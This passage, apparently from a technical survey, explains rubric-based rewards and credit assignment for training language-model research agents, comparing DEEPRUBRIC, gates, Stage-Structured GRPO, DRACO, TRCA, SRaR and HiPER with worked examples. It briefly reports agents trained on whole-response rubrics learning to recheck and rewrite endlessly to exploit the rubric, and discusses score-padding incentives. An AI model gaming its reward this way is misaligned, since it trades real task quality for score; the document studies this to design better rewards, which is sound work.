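Whoever writes a rubric has to know what the parts of the task are. A language model that writes one for the bus question has to guess what evidence exists, so it may overlook an important issue or require a figure that nobody has published. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collect the evidence first and then derive both the question and the criteria from it.

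The process starts with a topic from a collection of documents. A language model turns the topic into a broad question and retrieves documents about it. The model then proposes narrower questions, retrieves documents for each, and keeps a question only if some of the documents help to answer it. For electric buses, one branch might run from "How well do they perform?" to "How does cold weather affect them?" to "How much range do they lose below freezing?" A branch ends when the model can't find a narrower question that the documents help to answer, or when the branch reaches the maximum depth of three.

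The model then works back up the tree, merging the questions into one research task and turning the most useful endpoints into weighted criteria. Factual criteria come with supporting documents, but logical criteria, such as "weighs lower running costs against the higher purchase price", don't, because they concern the report's reasoning. A second model checks that the evidence supports the criteria, that the task requires what the rubric rewards, and that no criterion repeats another or combines several demands. It can correct or discard faulty examples, and 9,064 of about 10,000 remained after this step.

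Zhu and colleagues used these examples to train an eight-billion-parameter model with about 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. It did about as well as DR Tulu, an agent that Shao and colleagues trained with roughly 13 times as many GPU-hours. Better rubrics may explain much of the difference, but the two projects also used different training questions, judges and search tools, so the ratio doesn't measure the quality of the rubrics.

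The method suits training, where any good question will do, but it is less useful to the council, which already has a question. The criteria can also go out of date when the documents they are based on do. If a factual criterion uses a range test from 2019, a judge may mark down an agent that found a better figure from 2026.

A rubric can divide a task both by parts and by time. Winter range, for example, is one part of the bus question, and it comes up in all four stages. Using a criterion from the tree, a grader would check whether the report gives a well-supported figure. That is fair to any route the agent took, but it can miss a lucky guess, which stage criteria are more likely to catch. A rubric could therefore use a tree of evidence for the Answer stage and short separate lists for the earlier stages.

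### Weighted means and gates

The grades on individual criteria eventually have to be combined into a score. With a weighted mean, a high grade on one criterion makes up for a low grade on another. This is often right, since a thorough report with one missing figure deserves most of the marks, but it also lets good searching offset a wrong conclusion.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the content rubric makes up half of the training reward. The rest comes from correct formatting (0.2), good citations (0.2) and sufficient use of search (0.1). In principle, an off-topic report could fail every content criterion and still score 0.5 if it met the formatting, citation and search requirements. Li and colleagues left out separate rewards for format, citation and tool use.

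A gate is a condition that the work must satisfy before anything else counts. With gates, the score becomes

$$S = g \cdot M$$

where *M* is the weighted mean and *g* is 1 if the work passes every gate and 0 otherwise.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores most of its tasks this way. Its 1,490 tasks are based on professional work, and more than 250 experts helped develop them. In one kind of task, the agent programs a cutting machine, and the accuracy of the finished piece earns points only if the machine doesn't collide with anything. Another common gate is that the file has to open. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, gives zero to any solution that fails its correctness check. When the task is to speed up a program, the new version also has to run faster than the original to score anything.

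Gates remove credit only for failures that their authors foresaw, and even with gates, a mean score can make an agent's work look much better than it is. In the easiest of three tiers in *Agents' Last Exam*, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7 points out of 100 but earned full marks on only 38.1% of the tasks. In the hardest tier, it averaged 11.2 points and completed no tasks.

Under the strictest rule, an agent must meet every criterion to pass. *MyPCBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a personal computer, reports both a weighted mean and a "perfect" score that requires meeting every criterion. An evaluator can publish both numbers and let readers choose between them. The choice of rule matters more in training, which usually has to reduce the results to one reward.

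### A complete rubric for the bus question

The rubric below covers all four stages and has one gate. The last column grades a fifth invented attempt, E. In this example, the longest route is 240 km a day, with no chance to recharge. The agent finds a winter range of 170 km in a report from another town's bus operator and records both figures correctly in its Review. The agent's own report then recommends replacing every bus in the fleet, including those on the longest route.

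| Stage | Criterion | Weight | Attempt E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Lists winter range on the longest route as something to find out | 2 | yes |
| Plan | Names a finding that would count against electric buses | 2 | no |
| Research | Finds a winter range figure from a source that doesn't sell buses | 3 | yes |
| Research | Finds prices for both kinds of bus and for charging equipment | 3 | yes |
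| Research | If a search fails, changes the wording or the source | 1 | not applicable |
| Review | Marks the evidence on costs, range and charging as strong, disputed or missing | 2 | yes |
| Review | Gives every main point in the outline a source | 2 | yes |
| Answer | Compares lifetime costs, including charging equipment | 3 | yes |
| Answer | Specifies how many buses to replace and by when | 2 | yes |
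| Answer | Tells the council what would change the recommendation | 1 | no |
| Gate | Makes a recommendation that the agent's own evidence doesn't rule out | – | fail |

None of the agent's searches failed, so the criterion about failed searches doesn't apply, which leaves 20 points. Attempt E earns 2 of 4 points for Plan, 6 of 6 for Research, 4 of 4 for Review and 5 of 6 for Answer. Its weighted mean is 17/20 = 0.85, but with the gate it scores 0.

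A score of 0.85 is far too high for advice that would leave buses stranded every winter. Replacing the gate with an ordinary criterion of weight 4 would lower the mean only to 17/24, or 0.71. The criterion would need a weight of more than 14 to bring the score below 0.5, while all the other weights add up to 20.

The gate also changes the ranking. Suppose another agent gathers less evidence, recommends electric buses only for the short routes and scores 0.55. It ranks below attempt E on the mean alone, but above it when the gate is applied.

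The gate requires the report to make a recommendation, and one that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the gate only prohibited recommendations that the evidence rules out, an agent that did the first three stages perfectly and handed in a blank report would pass and score 14/20, or 0.7.

A gate makes the whole score depend on one verdict, so that verdict has to be reliable. Sun and colleagues use programs for most of their checks and reject any task whose only test is to ask a model whether the result looks correct. The bus gate needs a judge to compare the recommendation with the evidence. This is critical analysis, and *Autorubric* found that judges are especially likely to disagree on it. It would be sensible to ask several judges and set the score to zero only if they agree that the recommendation fails.

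In training, a gate can also penalize good work. If it sets all of attempt E's scores to zero, the update discourages the excellent research along with the bad conclusion, as an outcome reward would. Applying the gate only to the Answer score would leave the attempt with 0.5 for Plan, 1 for Research, 1 for Review and 0 for Answer. If every attempt in a group fails a gate on the whole score, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from them. When comparing finished agents, though, the gate should cover the whole score, because the council bears the consequences of the recommendation.

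### What makes a criterion usable

In their survey, Chen and colleagues expect rubric criteria to be explicit, organized, independent of one another and verifiable. Dividing a task into stages makes some of these properties harder to achieve.

A stage criterion should concern something the judge can observe within that stage. For example, the judge can tell from the plan alone whether the agent listed winter range as something to find out, but not whether "the plan leads to a good report". If the judge can also see the report, it may give too much credit to a plan that led to a good report by luck. To check for this problem, Li and colleagues had the judge grade the first three stages of 265 attempts twice, once with the final answer visible and once without it. The judge gave the same grade on 89.9% of 2,045 criteria. That is reassuring, but they don't report how often the judge changes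 its grade when it reads the same text twice, so we can't tell how many of the changed grades came from seeing the answer.

The easiest things to check, such as whether a plan contains a planning rubric, are often worthless as criteria. Li and colleagues forbid criteria that only check whether a tag exists, as well as vague ones such as "good research quality". People who know the work can help write criteria that are neither trivial nor vague. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had experts write down how they expect an office task to proceed and turned those expectations into observable criteria. Judges using these criteria reached a kappa of 0.60 and were more reliable than judges using only rubrics written by a language model.

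A criterion shouldn't duplicate another, or the rubric will count one success or failure twice. Li and colleagues tell their judge not to write positive and negative versions of the same idea, such as "cites independent sources" and "relies on manufacturers". Duplicates across stages are harder to spot. In the bus rubric, one Plan criterion asks for a finding that would count against electric buses, and one Answer criterion asks what would change the recommendation. These serve different purposes, since the first should guide the agent's searches and the second helps the council decide what to watch for. Still, an agent that never considers that it might be wrong will fail both, as attempt E did, and lose 3 points for what may be a single weakness.

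Winter range is also repeated in the Plan and Research criteria, but this repetition has a purpose. An agent that forgets winter range in its plan can still come across it during a search and adapt. A judge needs the Plan criterion to catch the oversight and the Research criterion to catch the recovery.

Finally, a criterion has to allow different valid methods. "Checks the manufacturer's website before comparing prices" is easy to observe, but it would fail an agent that went straight to another town's trial and found better evidence. It is safer to describe what the agent should have at the end of the stage and leave the method open. The bus rubric requires a winter range figure from any source that doesn't sell buses. For the same reason, the first Review criterion names costs, range and charging instead of requiring the agent to cover "every item on its list", which would be easiest for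 the agent with the shortest list.

Some criteria apply only if something happens, like the one about failed searches. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, has its judge score each criterion +1 for a pass, −1 for a failure and 0 if the situation never arose. This stops an agent from earning points for recovering from errors it never made. But if a trainer adds up the scores, an agent that makes a mistake and recovers will score one point higher than one that makes no mistake.

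Leaving the criterion out of the mean, as in the grading of attempt E, nearly solves this. If one of E's searches had failed and the agent had recovered, E would have scored 18/21, or 0.857, instead of 0.85. This bonus for having had trouble is tiny, and an attempt that is otherwise perfect gets none. Keeping the criterion's weight in the denominator would be worse, because attempt E would then score 17/21, or 0.81, and lose points because its searches all worked.

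### Tasks whose stages interleave

Few long tasks go straight from planning to answering. The most common complication is a change of plan, which Li and colleagues treat as part of Research. Their judge counts everything up to the end of the first plan as Plan, and everything from there to the last search as Research. An agent that leaves winter range out of its first plan, comes across it during a search and rewrites the plan therefore loses marks for Plan but may gain some for adapting in Research. This works fairly well for a report, because the agent can't write a sound conclusion until it has most of the evidence.

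Programming is harder to divide into consecutive stages. A programmer may plan, write, test and fix the same piece of code thirty times in an afternoon, and often learns from the tests that the plan was wrong. The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* routinely mix commands, graphical software, file editing and web research. Dividing such work into four consecutive stages would either forbid useful backtracking or put nearly all the work into one middle stage, whose single score would be little help in judging any particular decision.

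One alternative is to label short stretches of work by purpose wherever they occur, as Wang and colleagues did using eight stages. Planning can then appear five times in one attempt and once in another. If each stretch of planning earns its own points and the trainer adds them up, an agent can raise its score by splitting one plan into five. Grading all the planning in an attempt together removes that incentive. The labels may also be wrong, especially when one step serves two purposes, such as a test the agent runs both to check its code and to decide what to build next.

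Another option is to divide the task by its parts instead of by time. Whether the program passes its tests doesn't depend on the order in which the agent wrote it, so a tree of requirements works for interleaved tasks without any stage boundaries. But the tree can't be used to assess how the agent produced the result. A compromise is to let the agent set its own subgoals as it works and to grade its progress on each.

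## Assigning credit to stages and steps

Once the judge has graded the parts of an attempt, the training software still has to determine which of the agent's tokens to make more likely, and by how much. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so an outcome reward would reinforce wrong steps in solutions with the right answer and discourage correct steps in solutions with the wrong answer. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged each reasoning step in 1,000 solutions that an eight-billion-parameter model wrote to mathematics problems. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with the right answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with the wrong answer.

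A judge can divide the credit more finely by grading each stage separately, or by grading the whole attempt and naming the steps responsible for each verdict. Alternatively, the software can check what each action changed, without a judge running during training.

### Passing later scores back to earlier stages

In Stage-Structured GRPO, Li and colleagues give each stage its own score. For each update, the agent makes eight attempts at each of 32 questions. The judge writes one set of criteria for each question, with weights from 1 to 3, and then scores each attempt separately, giving 0, 1 or 2 points on every criterion. If a criterion describes a fault, the software reverses the points so that avoiding the fault earns full marks. The stage score is the weighted average of the points within that stage, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

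If an agent learned from each stage score alone, it could learn to write plans that impress the judge and lead nowhere. Li and colleagues therefore use stage returns, which add the scores of later stages to a stage's own. In slightly simplified notation, the return of stage *k* in attempt *i* is

$$R_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{4} \lambda_{k,j}\, s_{i,j}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the judge's score for stage *j* and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much that score counts toward the return of stage *k*. A stage's own score counts in full, so $\lambda_{k,k} = 1$. Scores from earlier stages don't count at all, because nothing the agent does in Review can improve its plan. Together, the weights form a matrix that Li and colleagues call Λ.

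Take two new attempts at the bus question, again called A and B, and suppose that a score's weight halves with each stage after the one receiving credit. The return for A's plan is then 0.9 + 0.8/2 + 0.6/4 + 0.4/8 = 1.5.

| Stage | Score, A | Score, B | Return, A | Return, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Research | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Review | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
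| Answer | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The software now applies the GRPO formula to the returns for each stage separately, comparing plans with plans, research with research, and so on. Every token the agent wrote in a stage gets that stage's advantage. With only two attempts, the higher return always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1. The update therefore reinforces A's plan and research and B's review and answer, and it discourages the rest.

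If the reward depended only on the answer, attempt A would receive 0.4 and attempt B would receive 0.7. Training would then discourage every token of attempt A, including its better plan and better research, and reinforce every token of attempt B, including its plan, which scored 0.4.

The Review row shows a drawback of passing scores back. Both reviews scored 0.6, so the difference between their returns comes entirely from the answers. If A's answer was poor because its review produced a muddled outline, the lower return usefully corrects the judge's score. If the review was fine and the agent wrote the answer badly, the update discourages a good review. The method can't distinguish these cases within one group and relies on such errors averaging out over many groups.

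Another weakness of comparing reviews with reviews is that each one starts from whatever its agent found, and an agent with little research to work from has a harder job. Plans can be compared fairly because all the plans in a group start from the same question. One remedy is to use a second model that predicts the return from the agent's situation at the start of the stage. Li and colleagues decided against this because the criteria keep changing and long attempts are expensive to run.

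### The weights in practice

Li and colleagues' own weights don't fade with distance. Each row below shows what counts toward the return of one stage.

| Return for | Plan score | Research score | Review score | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Research | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Review | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

In a plan's return, the answer three stages later counts twice as much as the research right after the plan. This ties all the earlier work to the report, which is what the council will read. But it brings the method closer to an outcome reward than the halving example suggests, because the answer makes up 29% of the highest possible return for a plan (0.8 out of 2.8), compared with 7% under halving.

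With these weights, the research returns in the example are 1.36 for A and 1.30 for B, so A leads only narrowly despite a much better research score (0.8 against 0.5). If B's answer had scored 0.8 instead of 0.7, B's research return would have risen to 1.38, and the update would have discouraged A's better research. The choice of weights therefore matters a lot, but none of the comparison runs varied them, so there is no evidence that 0.8 is better than 0.2, or that passing scores back is better than leaving each stage with its own score.

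### Whether stage scores improved training

Li and colleagues compared four training recipes, starting from the same model each time. The baseline was Shao and colleagues' method, in which an evolving rubric grades only the answer. The second recipe added stage scores and stage returns to the baseline. The third instead added reflection training, in which the model learns to write advice based on its finished attempts and can consult it during later training attempts. The fourth added both.

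After 600 updates, stage scores and reflection training each produced a higher average than the baseline, and the full recipe produced the highest. None of the models could consult saved advice during the test, so this advantage came from training.

The comparison is encouraging but small. The researchers ran each recipe once, for about eight days on 16 GPUs, and tested the resulting model on 100 questions from each benchmark to limit the cost. Another run of the same recipe might easily score somewhat higher or lower, and nobody has measured how much scores vary between runs.

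The design also leaves open the main question of whether assigning credit to stages helps. The stage recipe gives the judge more criteria, covering parts of the attempt that the baseline never grades, and it also applies each score to particular tokens. The comparison lacks a fifth recipe that averages the four stage scores into one number and gives every token the same advantage. If that recipe did just as well, the benefit would come from grading more of the work rather than from assigning credit to stages.

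Li and colleagues trained the full recipe for 1,400 updates, which raised its average on complete test sets from 49.2 to 55.5. DR Tulu finished lower, at 53.6, but it started at 46.0 and so gained more from reinforcement learning (7.6 points against 6.3), although it trained for 1,900 updates. The two projects used different search tools and different teachers for the initial training, so neither set of numbers provides much evidence about stage scores.

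### Redistributing one grade among the steps

Under Stage-Structured GRPO, all the tokens in a stage share one advantage. If an agent runs ten searches and three are pointless, a good grade for the Research stage reinforces all ten. *DRACO* assigns credit to individual steps instead. The judge grades the finished attempt against one rubric and cites the steps responsible for each verdict. The software then moves the attempt's advantage toward or away from those steps.

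The method is for tasks in which nobody can check success automatically. The judge writes criteria from the task and from each attempt in the group, merges them, and marks each attempt as passing or failing every criterion that applies. The software drops any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes *p* of the remaining criteria and fails *f*, its reward is

$$r = \frac{p - f}{p + f}$$

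which ranges from −1 to 1. Ordinary GRPO turns the rewards in the group into one advantage *A* for each attempt.

Next comes the quality of each step. If $p_j$ of the criteria that cite step *j* passed and $f_j$ failed, then

$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j + f_j}$$

and a step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The weight of a step depends on whether the attempt did better or worse than its group:

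$$w_j = \begin{cases} q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

In a better attempt, the good steps deserve most of the reinforcement. In a worse one, the bad steps deserve most of the discouragement. Finally, every token in step *j* gets the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and *N* is the number in all the steps together.

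One of the training tasks asks the agent to accept all pending payment requests from the user's coworkers and friends. Suppose an agent takes three steps. It looks up who the coworkers and friends are (50 tokens), approves their requests on the first page of the list without opening the second (100 tokens), and declares the task complete (50 tokens). The criteria and verdicts in this example are invented.

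| Criterion | Verdict | Steps cited |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the contact list to decide who is eligible | pass | 1 |
| Approves only eligible requests | pass | 1 and 2 |
| Reads every page of requests | fail | 2 |
| Confirms that the approvals went through | fail | 3 |

The reward is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. Suppose the other attempts were worse and this one is a standard deviation above the group's mean, so *A* = 1. The qualities of the three steps are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5. Step 1 gets 1/1.5 of the total advantage, or 200 × 0.667 = 133.3, spread over its 50 tokens.

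| Step | Tokens | Quality | Total for the step | Per token | Per token if *A* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up contacts | 50 | 1 | 133.3 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 2. Approves requests | 100 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| 3. Declares completion | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |
| All steps | 200 | | 200 | | |

Ordinary GRPO would give each of the 200 tokens an advantage of 1, which also adds up to 200. The two totals always match. Step *j* receives $n_j a_j = A N w_j / \sum_k w_k$ in total, and the fractions $w_j / \sum_k w_k$ add up to 1, so the steps together receive *AN*, whatever the judge decided. The token count $n_j$ cancels out of the step's total, so an agent can't earn more credit for a step by padding it.

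The method's main restriction is that a step's advantage can shrink to zero but never change sign. In the example, step 3 was a mistake, but the update neither reinforces nor discourages it because the attempt as a whole beat its group. Stage-Structured GRPO, by contrast, can reinforce the plan and discourage the answer in the same attempt.

Each step's quality is usually judged on little evidence. In the logged training run, the median step had one citation, so a single verdict typically decided whether the step's quality was 0 or 1.

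### DRACO on AppWorld

The researchers tested the method on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which the agent works by writing code. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks for 100 updates, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's two test sets and on the banking part of τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations. The harder AppWorld test set includes apps absent from training, and the agent never trained on τ-bench.

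| Training reward | AppWorld, normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld, harder (417 tasks) | τ-bench (97 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Outcome: passes the task's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| New criteria for each group | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| New criteria with step credit (full method) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
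| Full method, agent's own model as judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

In each of the last two comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the judge, both runs use the same kind of rubric but only one assigns credit to steps. They therefore separate the effect of step credit from that of the rubric, which the experiment of Li and colleagues does not. In one comparison, step credit added 3.2 points on the normal set, 2.2 on the harder set and 0.7 on τ-bench (less than one task out of 97). In the other, which used the fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the normal set and slightly lowered the other two scores.

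Under this formula, step credit often has no effect with a fixed rubric. If an attempt passes every criterion, all its steps have the same quality, so the software can't favor one over another. This happened in 76.4% of attempts with the fixed rubric, and in 91.9% by the last quarter of training. In the full method, which uses new criteria for each group, it happened in 48.1%, so step credit was still inactive about half the time.

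On the harder set, the gap between the full method and the plain fixed rubric shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.0, or about four tasks. The plain fixed rubric did better on that set by a stricter measure, the percentage of tasks the agent completes in all three tries (45.6 against 43.9). The scores are averages over several saved versions of each model, but *DRACO* acknowledges that nobody repeated the training runs. The 3.2-point gain is the best evidence so far that crediting steps helps, but it comes from one pair of runs on one benchmark.

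Surprisingly, an outcome reward based on the benchmark's own tests did worse than GPT-5.4, a judge that never saw the test results. This may be partly because an outcome reward records only whether the agent passed, while GPT-5.4 gives several verdicts on each attempt. GPT-5.4 also draws on its own knowledge. When the researchers replaced it with the model they were training, the normal-set score fell to 81.1, close to the 80.0 from the outcome reward. Some of the improvement from 69.4 to 85.3 is unrelated to reward quality, because training on random rewards reached 74.0.

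The self-judge had the highest score on τ-bench, but its lead over the full method was again less than one task. When the researchers replayed the judge's calls through a simpler self-judge, it passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those GPT-5.4 had passed. This leniency is a particular problem here because step credit can't distinguish between steps without some failures.

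Step credit can also be derived from an outcome reward. SALT, which compares steps across successful and unsuccessful attempts, scored 66.2 on the normal set with an older model, Qwen2.5-32B. The same model scored 62.9 with DRACO. These results don't justify ignoring a reliable test of success when one is available.

### Rewarding changes of state

An outcome reward is least useful when the agent almost always fails. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) ran a small model on several long tasks before training, and 96.5% of its attempts failed. In 85.6% of the groups of attempts, none succeeded, so those groups would have given GRPO no training signal. Yet human annotators and a strong language model found that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts contained something useful for training, such as a correctly executed command or some progress on the task.

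The method grades each change of state, the difference between the agent's situation before and after an action. It uses three fixed types of rubric item. An Evidence item rewards an action that reveals something relevant, an Execution item rewards one that completes part of the task, and an Invalidity item penalizes a command that the environment can't carry out. A language model writes the items for each type of task before training begins, and no judge model runs during training.

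The software computes two rewards from these items. The foundational reward counts every item that an action satisfies, including items that earlier actions satisfied. The breakthrough reward counts only Evidence and Execution items that the agent satisfies for the first time. By default, the reward for a step is

$$r_t = 0.2\, r_t^{\text{foundational}} + 0.8\, r_t^{\text{breakthrough}}$$

Suppose that a household task asks the agent to cool an apple, and that each item is worth 0.5 points (an invented value).

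| Action | Foundational | Breakthrough | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the apple | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Looks at the apple again | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Cools the apple in the fridge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Issues a command that doesn't exist | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

With the breakthrough reward, repetition earns much less, but looking at the apple ten times would still earn about as much as two discoveries. Penalties shrink too, because only the foundational reward includes them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the foundational reward, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

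For each step, the software then adds up the rewards from that step to the end of the attempt, including the environment's reward for success, and compares the total with those for steps that agents took in similar situations. In an online shop, for example, it might compare actions on the same product's page. This avoids unfairly comparing reviews that start from different evidence, but it only works when similar situations recur. Two research agents that have each read twenty documents will rarely be in the same position. The final advantage is the sum of this step comparison and the usual comparison between whole attempts.

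The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Each rate is an average over three training runs. The two models are the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
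| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

GiGPO also compares steps taken in similar situations but has no rubric, so its comparison with TRCA is the closest test of what the rubric items contribute. TRCA's gains over GiGPO are large, especially on WebShop. GraphGPO, which maps how situations lead to one another and credits progress toward success, is a stronger competitor. TRCA's lead over GraphGPO is clearer on WebShop than on ALFWorld, where the gap is well within the variation between runs (2.7 points for the smaller TRCA model). On seven sets of search questions, TRCA beat the best alternative by an average of 1.9 points with a 3B model and 1.1 points with a 7B model.

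These tasks suit the method because software can recognize the events that make up progress, such as cooling the apple. The bus question has a few events like this, including finding a price, but software can't tell from a change of state whether the agent has weighed two conflicting range tests sensibly. Items written in advance for each type of task would also miss anything specific to this council and its longest route.

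Xie and colleagues' step-wise rubric method, SRaR, has a similar structure but applies to mathematical reasoning. Its items reward standard good practice, penalize known mistakes and give a bonus for insights such as checking an answer another way. A judge assigns each item to one numbered step of the solution. The software compares the step scores across attempts and adds them to the advantage from the outcome reward. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with Rubrics as Rewards, by 3.57 points for an 8B model and 2.75 points for a 32B model. On one competition, the share of attempts that reached the right answer through entirely correct steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

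Normalizing the outcome part separately keeps rubric scores from distorting the outcome comparison, but the step scores are still part of the sum, so a step that the judge scores highly still gets reinforced. Xie and colleagues' claim that an attempt can't raise its overall advantage by exploiting the rubric is therefore too strong. Agents trained on whole-response rubrics had learned to recheck and rewrite their work endlessly, which they did in 48.1% of attempts. The new method reduced this to 26.5%.

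The comparison between steps also assumes that step 3 of one solution corresponds to step 3 of another. That may be roughly true of a short proof, but in a research task, step 20 could be a search in one attempt and a conclusion in another.

### Judge calls and known outcomes

The methods differ in how much judging they need and in whether they can work without a test of success.

| Method | Judge calls during training | Uses a known outcome | Gives credit to | Can reinforce and discourage within one attempt |
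|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-Structured GRPO | 9 for a group of 8 | no | stages | yes |
| DRACO | about 20 for a group of 6 | no | steps | no |
| TRCA | none | yes | steps | yes |
| SRaR | 1 for each attempt | yes | reasoning steps | yes |

Li and colleagues' version of stage scoring gets all four stage scores for an attempt from one judge call, so *DRACO*'s criticism that stage scoring needs a separate call at every position doesn't apply to it. Their method uses about a third as many calls per attempt as DRACO, which has the judge propose criteria, grade and assign responsibility in separate calls. The 20 calls for each group cost $1,607 in total over 100 updates, or about 17 cents an attempt. Using the agent's own model as the judge reduced the total to $316.

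For the bus question, the need for a known outcome matters more than the price. The question has no answer key, so the council's agent could not use TRCA or SRaR as published. A trainer could replace the missing outcome with a judge's grade for the report, but the outcome part of the advantage would then be no more reliable than the rest.

### When the judge blames the wrong step

In the payment example, the agent went wrong in step 2, when it ignored the second page of requests. If the judge notices the problem but cites step 1, the qualities become 0.67, 1 and 0. If the attempt beat its group, the total for step 2 then rises from 66.7 to 120, so the faulty step gets more reinforcement than the sound one before it. If the attempt did worse than its group, the update discourages step 1, which was fine, and doesn't discourage step 2 at all. Because the total is fixed, a wrong citation can't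 turn reinforcement into discouragement, but the formula doesn't correct the judge's mistake.

Stage returns correct some of a judge's mistakes in assigning blame, but not all. Suppose that an agent does thin research and then invents a figure to fill the gap, and that the judge deducts 0.3 from one stage score. A judge that detects the thin research would deduct it from Research, which would lower the research return by 0.3 and the plan return by 0.12. A judge that detects only the invented figure would deduct it from Answer. With Li and colleagues' weights, the research return would still fall by 0.24, so most of the penalty would reach the right stage. The plan and review returns would also fall by 0.24, although those stages may not have been at fault.

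A deduction from one stage doesn't change the returns for later stages. If the agent planned well and wrote badly, but the judge takes the 0.3 off Plan, the return for Answer stays the same and the bad writing isn't penalized.

This asymmetry may be useful, because judges seem more likely to notice a late symptom than an early cause, as in the snooker attempt. DRACO would assign the blame to the later step, while passing scores back would send at least part of it toward the beginning. Li and colleagues also prove that stage credit is closer to ideal credit than an answer-only reward is when the information it adds outweighs the judge's errors, but whether a real judge meets that condition has to be measured.

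TRCA runs no judge during training, so it avoids a judge's random errors. Those errors partly cancel over thousands of attempts, though, while a badly written item biases training in the same direction on every attempt at that type of task.

*DRACO* acknowledges that better final scores don't establish that credit reached the right steps, because a model can improve even when some credit is misplaced. A direct test would compare the steps a judge cites with the steps experts consider responsible. The research attempts in which Wang and colleagues labeled the errors would be a good place to start.

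## Rewarding planning and execution separately

Scoring each stage separately works best when the agent plans once, at the start. If the agent keeps changing its plan, it alternates between planning and acting, and it can make more sense to assign credit by the kind of decision. In a two-level agent, a planner sets a subgoal, such as "find a winter range figure", and an executor chooses actions to reach it. The planner and executor are often one language model writing different parts of the same output, but training can still give each part its own advantage.

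### Options and subgoals

The idea comes from the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). An option is a course of action that lasts for several steps. It consists of the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. A robot with the option "go to the kitchen" can choose between rooms without considering every turn of its wheels. A delivery that takes 200 movements might need only four such choices, which leaves far fewer decisions between each choice and the final reward.

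Early methods needed a fixed list of options. Later methods learned what each option does, but a person still had to choose how many options to use. A language model doesn't need a preset number of options because it can write any subgoal in words.

*ArCHer* by Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) pioneered two-level reinforcement learning for language agents, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment. One level learns how valuable whole turns are, and the other uses those values to train the model's choice of tokens within each turn.

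*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses subgoals and actions as the two levels. At every turn, the agent writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. The turns that share a subgoal form a segment. The agent doesn't list its subgoals in advance, so it can adapt them to what it finds.

### Three advantages

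HiPER learns from the environment's success signal and uses no rubric or judge. To divide that signal, it trains a critic, a second model that predicts future reward. For a situation *s*, the critic predicts $V^{\text{high}}(s)$, the reward to expect if the agent chooses a new subgoal, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$, the reward to expect if the agent pursues the subgoal *o*.

Peng and colleagues call their method hierarchical advantage estimation. Within a segment, the executor's advantage at turn *t* is

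$$A^{\text{low}}_t = \sum_{\ell=t}^{\text{end}} (\gamma\lambda)^{\ell-t}\,\big[r_\ell + \gamma V^{\text{next}}_\ell - V^{\text{low}}(s_\ell,o)\big]$$

where $r_\ell$ is the reward at turn $\ell$ and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. $V^{\text{next}}_\ell$ is the critic's prediction for the following turn. It is $V^{\text{low}}$ inside the segment and $V^{\text{high}}$ at the segment's last turn, where the agent is about to choose again. The setting $\lambda$ runs from 0, which relies on the critic's next prediction, to 1, which relies on the rewards that follow.

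For the planner, the method treats segment *k* as one long step. If the segment starts at turn $b_k$, lasts $d_k$ turns and collects the discounted reward $R_k$, the advantage of its subgoal is

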